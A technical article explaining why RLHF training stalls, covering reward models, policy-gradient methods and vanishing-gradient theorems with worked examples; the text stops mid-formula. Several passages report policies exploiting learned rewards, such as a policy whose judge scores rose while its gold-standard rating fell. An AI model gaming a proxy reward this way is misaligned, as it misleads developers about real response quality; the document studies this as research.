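# Optimisation difficulties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

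## How human comparisons become changes to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People are shown pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method suits tasks where a good response is easier to recognise than to specify. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a summary is clear or a refusal tactful, but a reader can usually pick the better of two.

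The last step is an optimisation problem, and it can stall. A stall is a long stretch of training with little gain in the quality that people care about, even though better responses exist. The reward may stop rising, or it may keep rising while the responses stop improving. Several parts of the training loop can cause a stall, so finding the cause starts with understanding how the loop works.

The present form of RLHF goes back to 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human preferences for text continuation and summarisation. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Stiennon and colleagues produced summaries that people rated more highly in 2020 by optimising a learned preference model, and Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT in 2022, whose responses people preferred to those of much larger models without such training.

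Learned preference rewards now take up a smaller part of training than they did then. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning entirely for mathematics, code and agent work, because a program that checks the answer is harder to fool than a learned judge. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's team made automatically checked tasks the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then ran RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and general interaction quality. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of eight stages in *Rufus-Air*, reasoning that a learned reward is easy to game and that a late stage limits the exposure. RLHF still raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.06% to 89.05% for hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% for creative writing. In that benchmark, an automated judge compares responses to open-ended prompts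 with those of a fixed older model. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

Laboratories differ over how much human labelling the reward still needs. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and used it to train an "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF. The team then trained the final Super model to match the token probabilities of this teacher and several other specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing reward models that output only a number and need extensive human annotation with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response and grades it against a rubric. The paper says this approach needed only a small set of human annotations. By contrast, the generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from public collections of human preferences and synthetic safety data.

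Policy-gradient methods work in much the same way whatever produces the reward, and their gains need not level off at scale. Reflection generated over 100 million sampled responses in four weeks of reinforcement learning and saw no sign of a plateau (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). However, Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agent tasks, which are quite different from the matters of taste that RLHF is used for.

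### One prompt through the loop

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they take a pretrained model and raise the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of example responses. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the language model under training. The policy is treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. A frozen copy of the SFT model becomes the reference model, and later training penalises the policy for drifting from it. SFT also limits what reinforcement learning can do, because reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

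The model now writes two explanations. Response A compares sunlight to a mixture of colours that air scatters unequally; response B is correct but leans on the term "Rayleigh scattering". An annotator prefers A. To learn from this choice, the reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

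Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to people's choices. If an annotator prefers A, but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.38. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient for each score has a magnitude of 0.62, the probability the model gave to B being preferred, and it shrinks as the predictions improve.

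The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. When Chang and colleagues ran one open reward model over public preference datasets, the responses that people had preferred averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. A negative score therefore does not mean that a response is bad. Chang and colleagues also warn that the scores are noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better response.

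RLHF theory handles this gap by assuming an unknown ground-truth reward that encodes what people really prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. This definition ignores how far apart the reward model scores the two responses in a pair.

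Once the reward model exists, the annotator is no longer involved. The policy generates new responses to the prompt about the sky, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights. The changed policy then generates the next batch. This stage needs prompts but no stored responses. Chang and colleagues, for example, trained on 75,815 prompts from a human-preference dataset without using its responses or labels. Companies usually run the sequence more than once, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, teams in production keep revising the preference data and the reward model.

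### The objective and its gradient

The policy stage maximises expected reward minus a charge for drift:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

θ stands for the policy's weights, and the expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues use this form, as does *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a given prompt is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective penalises this shift. Developers include the penalty to preserve abilities that the model acquired in pretraining and SFT.

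Climbing this objective takes a gradient, and there is an obstacle. The policy picks discrete tokens, so no derivative passes through the act of sampling, and the possible responses are far too many to add up one by one. The standard way round is an identity from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Fix one prompt, leave the penalty aside for a moment, and write V for the expected reward:

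V = Σ π(y) r(y)

∇V = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The sums run over all responses y, and the middle step uses ∇π = π ∇log π. The result is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling a finite number of them, finding for each the change in weights that would make it more likely, multiplying that change by the response's reward, and averaging the results.

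Raw rewards make poor weights. If every response to the prompt about the sky scores between −8 and −4, this rule pushes down each response that happens to turn up in the sample, including the best one. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward. Doing so leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled response:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

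Subtracting b from the reward does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. But an estimate of the gradient from few samples usually has much less error when b is close to V. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage of the response. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

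The drift penalty can be handled in the same way. Its gradient is E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)] plus a second term, E[∇log π(y)], which is zero by the argument just given. An implementation can therefore subtract each response's share of the penalty from its reward, replacing r(y) with r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and otherwise proceed as before.

### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO compute the advantage

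Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an additional network called a critic. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the critic predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. Write V_t for the prediction just before token t, and R for the reward at the end of the response. The simplest advantage for token t is

A_t = R − V_t

Most implementations use a weighted version, A_t = δ_t + κδ_(t+1) + κ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t is the change in the prediction due to token t, and R replaces the prediction after the last token. When κ = 1, the sum equals R − V_t. Smaller values of κ make A_t depend more on the critic and less on how the sampled response happened to end. PPO also takes several steps on each batch. To stop the policy from moving too far on old samples, it maximises the average of min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 −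 ε, 1 + ε) A_t), where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* credits to Kool and colleagues (2019) and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), needs no critic. The policy samples k responses to the same prompt, and each response has the average reward of the others as its baseline:

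A_i = r_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Since the baseline for response i does not involve response i, the argument about the vanishing term applies exactly.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from work by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek in 2024 on mathematical reasoning. It also compares the responses in a group, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

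A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_k)) / std(r_1, …, r_k)

If four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO gives 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Dividing every reward by ten also divides the RLOO advantages by ten but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. Chang and colleagues object to this property when rewards are noisy. In a group of 16 where one response scores above 15 tied ones, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point, so a small grading error can count for as much as a real success. On web-search tasks with checkable answers, they compared two runs that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. The run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, rising from 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out prompts, while the other rose from 49.7 to 58.7. This is a single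 comparison on tasks outside RLHF proper, but the scaling arithmetic applies to any reward.

A reward model can also improve responses without changing the policy's weights. In Best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires N times as much generation for every answer. The method also helps with diagnosis, because it shows whether the policy can already produce responses that the reward model scores well above average.

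### One update by hand

A toy policy makes the sizes of these pushes visible. Let the prompt about the sky have only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let the policy hold one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all three. Raising logit i changes p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_j at the rate −p_i p_j. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient of expected reward on logit i:

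∂V/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − V)

Suppose A is a passable answer and the policy's habit, while C is the best answer and rare. The expected reward at the start is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.48. With a learning rate of 1, a single exact step produces these changes:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Advantage (r_i − V) | Gradient on logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
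| A | 0.4 | 0.700 | −0.08 | −0.056 | 0.682 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.250 | +0.12 | +0.030 | 0.265 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.050 | +0.52 | +0.026 | 0.053 |

Expected reward rises from 0.480 to 0.485. C's advantage is more than four times B's, but its gradient is smaller because each response's gradient is its advantage multiplied by its probability. If C had started with a probability of 0.0001, its gradient would have been about 0.00005. The drift penalty does not affect this first step because the policy and reference model are still identical, so the log ratio is zero for every response.

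Training a real language model can only approximate the exact step, because it uses a sample of responses. In a group of four responses from this policy, C does not appear 81% of the time. The usual update then has no direct information about C, so C's probability changes only as a side effect of adjusting the probabilities of A and B.

### What a flat curve can mean

During training, the quality of a model's responses, measured for example by their win rate against a fixed competitor, may level off for any of several reasons. These call for different remedies, and one of the remedies can make matters worse if the developer misdiagnoses the cause.

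Training may have reached the optimum of the objective. That optimum is not the policy with the highest reward. For a given prompt, the distribution that maximises expected reward minus the penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

which is the reference model, tilted towards well-scored responses. In the toy example with λ = 0.5, the best attainable policy still gives A a probability of 0.56, and expected reward comes to rest at 0.54 although C earns 1.0. With λ = 0.1, it comes to rest at 0.95. More steps or a better optimiser cannot move the first run past 0.54; a lower λ can.

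In another run the curve may be just as level while the objective is still far below its maximum. The optimiser is stuck because the quantities p_i(r_i − V) are close to zero. This happens when the good responses are very rare, as with C at 0.0001, or when the likely responses all earn nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that progress becomes very slow under the second condition. Divergence from the reference model helps to distinguish a stuck policy from one at its optimum, which has usually drifted noticeably. A stuck policy may have hardly moved, and lowering λ then does little because there is almost no penalty to remove. Best-of-N shows whether the policy can produce better responses. If C has a probability of 0.05, for example, the best of 64 samples will be C about 96% of the time. However, a large lead for Best-of-N does not by itself show that the optimiser is stuck,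 because a policy held back by a high λ would also produce one.

The remaining possibility is that the proxy reward no longer tracks the ground truth. Optimisation is then working, and the reward model's scores may keep rising while the responses level off or get worse. Only a measure outside the training loop can reveal this. One experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used 4-billion-parameter policies with judges of the same size, and rated the policies on a separate "gold" scale. Under a judge that was trained for the task and reasoned before its verdict, a policy's rating rose to 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no such training. Trained judges did not always lead to this result. When the judges gave only an answer, the policy under the trained judge led throughout and peaked at 961, against 476 for the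 other. A developer facing this problem would make it worse by lowering λ or using a faster optimiser, since either would move the policy further in the wrong direction.

A training run can show signs of both a stuck optimiser and a failing proxy. When Chang and colleagues trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset with broad and complex instructions, reward rose slowly, which suggested a stuck optimiser. But benchmark results for scientific reasoning and instruction-following also got worse, which suggested a failing proxy. The team attributed these problems to the reward model, which could not score those prompts reliably, and changed the prompts.

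## Why the gradient vanishes when likely responses earn similar rewards

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the policy's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward. Even if better responses exist and the reward model scores them correctly, they hardly affect the update if the policy almost never produces them.

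For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

V is the expected reward for the prompt, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. L is the length of the response in tokens, and STD is the standard deviation of reward over the policy's responses. γ is the largest norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the next-token logits with respect to the weights) at any point in any response, and it limits how strongly a change in the weights can move the logits. If L and γ stay the same while STD shrinks towards zero, the gradient must shrink too.

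### A shorter proof and a tighter bound

A textbook inequality leads to the same conclusion more quickly. With the expected reward as the baseline, the gradient is

∇V = E[(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)]

The first factor is the advantage. The second, which statisticians call the score, is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of the advantage is exactly STD, so

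‖∇V‖ ≤ STD · S, where S = √E[‖∇log π(y)‖²]

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) applies this argument to a safety cost learned from human comparisons. It adds a term to the cost model's training loss that favours more widely spread outputs.

The bound is linear in STD as long as S cannot grow without limit, and for a softmax language model it cannot. The score is a sum of one term per token. Given the tokens before it, each term averages zero over the policy's own choices, so the cross terms vanish when the sum is squared. Each token then adds at most γ² to the expected square, which gives S ≤ γ√L and

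‖∇V‖ ≤ √L · γ · STD

The linear bound is never weaker than the published one, because STD is at most 1 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. For a 100-token response with an STD of 0.001, the published bound is 6γ and the linear bound is 0.01γ, 600 times smaller.

The power of 2/3 comes from balancing two bounds in Razin and colleagues' proof. They split the responses by whether their reward is within a cutoff c of V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses outside the cutoff have a total probability of at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ · STD²/c² to the gradient. The rest contribute at most 2Lγc. Lowering c reduces the second bound but raises the first. Setting c to STD^(2/3) makes STD²/c² equal to c, and the two bounds add up to 6Lγ · STD^(2/3).

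An upper bound on the gradient based on the reward's standard deviation cannot shrink faster than the standard deviation. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are d and −d. The standard deviation is then d, and the gradients on the two logits are d/2 and −d/2, so halving d halves both the standard deviation and the gradient.

Both bounds are upper limits, so a wide spread of rewards does not guarantee a large gradient. The rewards might vary with features of the responses that a small change in the weights cannot make more or less common.

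### A good response with a probability of one in ten thousand

Suppose now that, for the same prompt about the sky, A and B are both useless and the policy almost never writes the good response, C. The expected reward is 0.0001. The table compares the gradient of expected reward with the gradient that supervised training on C would use.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward gradient on logit | Supervised gradient on logit |
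|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.00006 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3999 | 0 | −0.00004 | −0.3999 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1 | +0.0001 | +0.9999 |

The reward column uses the formula from the earlier toy policy, probability times advantage. C's advantage is almost 1, the largest possible here, but its probability is 0.0001, so the product is only about 0.0001. Supervised training instead raises log p(C), and the gradient of log p(C) with respect to C's logit is 1 − p(C), which is largest when C is rare.

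With a learning rate of 1, one supervised step raises C's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.00045, and C becomes the most likely response after six steps. One exact gradient step on expected reward raises it only to 0.000100015. C needs about 3,300 of these steps to double its probability and about 6,600 to become the most likely response. The first few doublings take most of the steps, because the gradient grows with C's probability.

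*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule for rewards of 0 or 1. If p is the probability of success, reinforcement learning follows ∇p, while maximum likelihood follows ∇log p, which equals ∇p/p. The maximum likelihood gradient is therefore larger by a factor of 1/p, or 10,000 in the example. The comparison is slightly biased against reinforcement learning, because the supervised step needs a copy of C, and RLHF is most useful when nobody has written C.

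The bounds can also be loose, as they are in this example. STD is 0.01, and L and γ are both 1 because the logits themselves are the weights. The linear bound is therefore 0.01 and the published bound 0.28, but the gradient's actual length is about 0.00012. When only one response succeeds and its probability p is small, the gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), which equals the reward variance, so the gradient shrinks with the square of STD.

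The rewards of likely responses can therefore have a small spread for two reasons. The responses may differ in quality but get nearly the same score from the reward model, or they may all be about equally bad while good responses are rare. Multiplying the rewards by a constant corrects for the first, apart from any error in the scores. It helps much less with the second, because good responses are rarely sampled and the gradient estimate is therefore noisy. In the example, a one-sample estimate of C's logit gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.01, a hundred times the gradient.

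Reward variance and gradient noise are different quantities. *MMR1* (2025) proves that if the score function has bounded length, the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate is at most a constant times the reward variance. A prompt with little reward variance therefore has a small gradient and little noise in absolute terms. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise, but the gradient itself stays small.

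### Low rewards, high rewards and PPO

Neither bound includes expected reward. Rewards enter the gradient only through their differences from V, and adding the same amount to every reward changes V by that amount, so the differences stay the same. A policy whose likely responses all earn −1 therefore gets the same near-zero gradient as one whose likely responses all earn 0.9. This does little harm to the second policy, which has little reward left to gain, but the first could gain up to two points and its update does not reflect that. If A and B earned −1 instead of 0, the gradient on C's logit would only double, to 0.0002.

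PPO changes the objective, so the theorem does not cover it automatically. At the start of each batch, however, the current policy is the one that generated the responses. Every probability ratio is 1, no clipping takes place, and the gradient of PPO's objective is exactly ∇V. As the policy takes further steps on the same batch, the two gradients can move apart. Razin and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

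(12 · L · γ / ε) · TV

Here ε is the clipping range and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all responses. PPO is designed to keep this distance small. The proof treats a whole response as one action with one probability ratio, but most implementations clip token by token. It also assumes exact advantages, whereas PPO uses a critic's estimates. The paper also proves a similar result for an older version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

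*DGRO* (2025) adapts the proof to responses sampled from an older policy. Its bound also scales with reward variance to the power of 1/3, but uses the variance under the policy that generated the responses. If the older policy produced only responses with similar rewards, the batch gives the current policy little to learn from, even if the current policy's own responses would vary more in reward.

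### How often it happened with GPT-2 and T5

The first evidence that this happens in practice comes from GPT-2 and T5-base, and is now mainly of historical interest because those models are far smaller than the ones used today. Razin and colleagues trained them with PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. For 5,000 training prompts per dataset, they sampled ten responses to each and measured the mean and spread of the rewards. For comparison, they trained the same models by SFT on the reference answers.

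In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward across responses. The three datasets were NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their likely responses scored equally badly.

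The correlations in the table are between a prompt's reward spread before training and the size of the change in its average reward.

| Dataset | Prompts with low reward and little spread | Reward before | After RL | After SFT | Correlation, RL | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | many | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | many | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
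| CommonGen | many | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 | fewer | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | fewer | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog | fewer | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | few | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning mostly changed rewards on prompts that already had some reward spread, while the effect of SFT was almost unrelated to spread. But a high correlation between spread and reward change does not by itself indicate an optimisation problem. On IMDB, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods, because most low-spread prompts already had a high reward and left little to improve.

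The average rewards fit the theory too. SFT beat reinforcement learning by 0.39, 0.21 and 0.06 on the three affected datasets. On the other four, the methods scored within 0.04 of each other, and reinforcement learning was ahead on three. But on every dataset except IMDB, the reward measured overlap with reference texts, which favoured SFT because it trained on them. The datasets also differ in many other ways. Most importantly, a prompt whose good responses are rare has a small expected gradient and is also hard to sample well, and these experiments cannot separate the two causes.

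### Training with exact gradients

To separate them, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. They used two image-classification datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and a sentence-similarity dataset, STS-B, whose scores they rounded to six levels. Each label served as a response.

Networks were first trained to spread their probability over five labels for each image or three for each sentence pair. One label was then chosen as correct and given a reward of 1, while all others were given −1. For 90% of the examples, the correct label was one to which the network already gave a high probability. For the remaining 10% it was not, so the network's likely labels all earned −1 and the rewards barely varied.

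The networks were a small multilayer perceptron for MNIST, a ResNet18 for CIFAR10 and a BERT-mini for STS-B. On all three datasets, reinforcement learning easily reached a high reward on examples with a wide spread of rewards, but not on the others within a reasonable time. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds. Since no step involved sampling, poor sampling cannot explain the difference. In a second version of the test, wrong labels earned a reward of 0.5, so the affected examples started with a fairly high average reward. Reinforcement learning struggled just as much, as the theory predicts.

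These experiments show that a vanishing gradient is enough to cause a stall. A real language model has too many possible responses for an exact calculation, so the experiments can't show how much of a stall in such a model comes from the gradient and how much from sampling.

The authors also worked out how long the delay lasts in a simplified model. It is a linear classifier with a softmax output, and its inputs are orthogonal, so training on one example does not affect another. They take one example that the classifier gets wrong, with equal probability on every wrong label, and ask how long training takes to make the correct label the most likely. They assume a learning rate close to zero. With STD measured at the start, the times are

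- reinforcement learning: at least of order 1/STD²
- SFT: at most of order ln(1/STD)

The three-response example shows where these rates come from. When p is small, STD² is proportional to p. Each step of reinforcement learning then multiplies p by a factor close to 1, so escaping takes time of order 1/p. SFT multiplies p by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the time grows only with ln(1/p). If STD falls from 0.1 to 0.01, 1/STD² becomes a hundred times larger, while ln(1/STD) doubles.

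The assumption of orthogonal inputs probably makes the linear model overstate the difficulty. In a language model, all prompts share the same weights, and learning to answer one question instead of continuing its text may make good answers to other questions more likely. Training on other prompts may therefore increase the gradient for a prompt where it is close to zero, which cannot happen in the linear model.

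### Why Adam does not solve the problem

Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This would enlarge a tiny gradient if there were a single affected prompt and the gradients were exact. In the three-response example, Adam would then take full-sized steps towards C.

In a normal batch, Adam rescales the gradient only after adding the contributions of all the prompts. Suppose that one prompt contributes 0.5 to the gradient of some weight and an affected prompt contributes 0.0001. Adam rescales the total, 0.5001, so the affected prompt still accounts for only 0.02% of the step. A higher learning rate doesn't change that share, because it multiplies both contributions equally. Razin and colleagues used Adam in the GRUE runs and in the main experiments with exact gradients, and the affected prompts still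 stalled. Plain gradient descent did worse than Adam in the exact-gradient tests.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the gradient separately for each prompt. When the likely responses differ slightly in reward, this restores a gradient of normal size but also magnifies scoring errors. When success is rare, it helps only partly. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, analyse GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 and find that the gradient still has a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Without the division, the factor would be p(1 − p), which is smaller.

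In the three-response example, dividing by the standard deviation raises the gradient on C's logit from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is still a hundred times smaller than the supervised gradient. This figure is calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, but GRPO estimates them from a group of sampled responses. A group of 16 would contain C only 0.16% of the time. In all other groups the rewards are identical, so the prompt produces no reward gradient.

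*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) applies Cauchy–Schwarz to a sampled group of G responses, using GRPO advantages that have not been divided by the standard deviation. If every score vector has length at most B, the paper bounds the expected squared length of the update by p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)B², where p is the policy's probability of success. The bound is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

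### Slow learning near a deterministic policy

Researchers knew before 2023 that softmax policies learn slowly when they are almost deterministic. This happens because the gradient for each choice's logit is the product of the choice's probability and advantage, as in the toy policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives this rule for softmax policies with a separate logit for each choice in each situation. When one choice has nearly all the probability, the others get almost no gradient. The favoured choice also gets almost none, because its own reward largely determines V and its advantage is therefore close to zero.

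*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes an experiment in which a policy has three choices, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Mei and Osband (2026), who repeated the run in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the rewards as 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The best choice has the largest advantage, but the second-best is five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast and it soon gets most of the probability. From then on, almost every choice the policy makes earns 0.9, and exact gradient steps needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations.

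The starting policy in the slow run had a reward standard deviation of about 0.19. The spread became small later, when training concentrated the policy on the second-best choice, so measuring it only at the start would have missed the problem.

Mei and Osband describe how such a policy can temporarily move away from the best choice. Choices worse than the favourite pull V below the favourite's reward, which gives the favourite a positive advantage. Because the favourite's probability is close to 1, its logit rises at almost the full rate, while the logit of the rare best choice hardly moves. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with a series of states in which the best action's logit keeps falling throughout early training. RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single action, so results that depend on a long series of decisions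 do not apply directly.

Mei and Osband propose weighting each term in the update by a function of its advantage and of how unlikely the choice was, which suppresses the harmful terms from rare bad choices. In a limiting version that drops every term with a negative advantage, their bound on the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance. They prove this for policies with a separate logit for each choice and show by a counterexample that the method can fail when situations share weights. It still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary policy gradient when a neural network was trained on an MNIST task, though that setting is very different from training a language model.

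Near-determinism is a special case of the 2023 theorem. If one response has a probability of 1 − η and rewards lie between −1 and 1, STD is at most 2√η, whatever the other responses earn. The gradient can also vanish without near-determinism. In the example with A, B and C, it vanishes because A and B earn the same reward, even though the most likely response has a probability of only 0.6.

The wider condition matters for language models because they rarely put nearly all their probability on one response. Even if each token in a 200-token response had a probability of 99%, the whole response would have a probability of only about 13%. But a model can word an unhelpful answer in thousands of ways that all earn the same low reward, so the gradient can vanish even when the wording varies widely.

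### Larger models and learned preference rewards

The 2023 experiments had two acknowledged gaps: the models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. In 2025, Razin and colleagues partly filled both. They trained Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters, using reward models of up to 8 billion. In their main comparison, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with seven reward functions, all on the same scale. The initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts). Seven reward functions and one policy are a small sample, and another high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement. Even so, the result shows that the effect is not limited to GPT-2 or to measures of text overlap.

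Razin and colleagues also prove in the 2025 paper that when reward variance is low, the higher-order derivatives of the objective are small too, which prevents the gradient from growing rapidly after a few steps. Without this result, a small initial gradient would not rule out quick progress. Raising expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order (average reward variance)^(−1/3), where the average is over the training prompts. The result holds for the full RLHF objective, including the penalty for drift, and for any language model with a softmax output.

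The general guarantee is much weaker than the one for the linear classifier. If the standard deviation of the reward falls to a tenth of its value on every prompt, the general result implies a minimum time about 4.6 times as long, while the linear result implies one 100 times as long. The actual delay for a given language model could be well above the general minimum, and neither paper measures it for the largest models in use.

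Results on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers support this, using policy-gradient methods like those in RLHF. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and used a small extra network to pick prompts with a high predicted STD. On a collection of over 3 million problems, this matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Picking such prompts also avoids groups of responses with identical rewards, so the speed-up does not come from larger expected gradients alone.

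It is harder to say how common affected prompts are in current RLHF. The GRUE runs started from pretrained models with no training in following instructions, whereas RLHF normally starts after SFT. In the 2023 tests, a short SFT stage greatly reduced the number of prompts with little spread in reward, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not help. The share of affected prompts is therefore probably higher on GRUE than in a modern run. The risk remains wherever SFT has left the policy with a strong tendency that the reward is supposed to reverse, since nearly all of its likely responses will then share the same fault.

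## How the reward model sets the speed of learning

The spread of rewards on a prompt depends on how likely the policy makes each response and how far apart the reward model scores them. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which does not measure the gap between scores, even though the size of the gradient depends on that gap.

Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 0.5, and people prefer the second. One reward model scores them 0.49 and 0.51, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are 100% accurate on this prompt because they rank the pair correctly, and the expected reward is 0.5 under each. The gradient on the preferred response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. This is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 under the second, or thirty times as much. The reward variances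 are 0.0001 and 0.09, a ratio of 900, because variance grows with the square of the scores' distance from their mean.

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. A wide gap between the scores of two responses that the policy almost never writes therefore adds almost nothing to the variance.

Reward-model training fits the gap between two responses' scores to how consistently people prefer one over the other. If 65% of annotators prefer the second response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the second response scores ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than the first. If only 50.5% prefer it, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.02. A small gap is therefore correct when annotators are almost evenly split. It is a problem when people would largely agree but the reward model gives the two responses nearly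 the same score because its training data lacked similar pairs.

### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues proved three results in 2025 about how long training takes to raise ground-truth reward. The first is the minimum time mentioned earlier, which grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. It covers gains in any reward, including the ground truth, although the variance in the formula is that of the proxy. For a gain of g, the time is at least

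min(1 − e^(−g/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))) / (8L²γ²) × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

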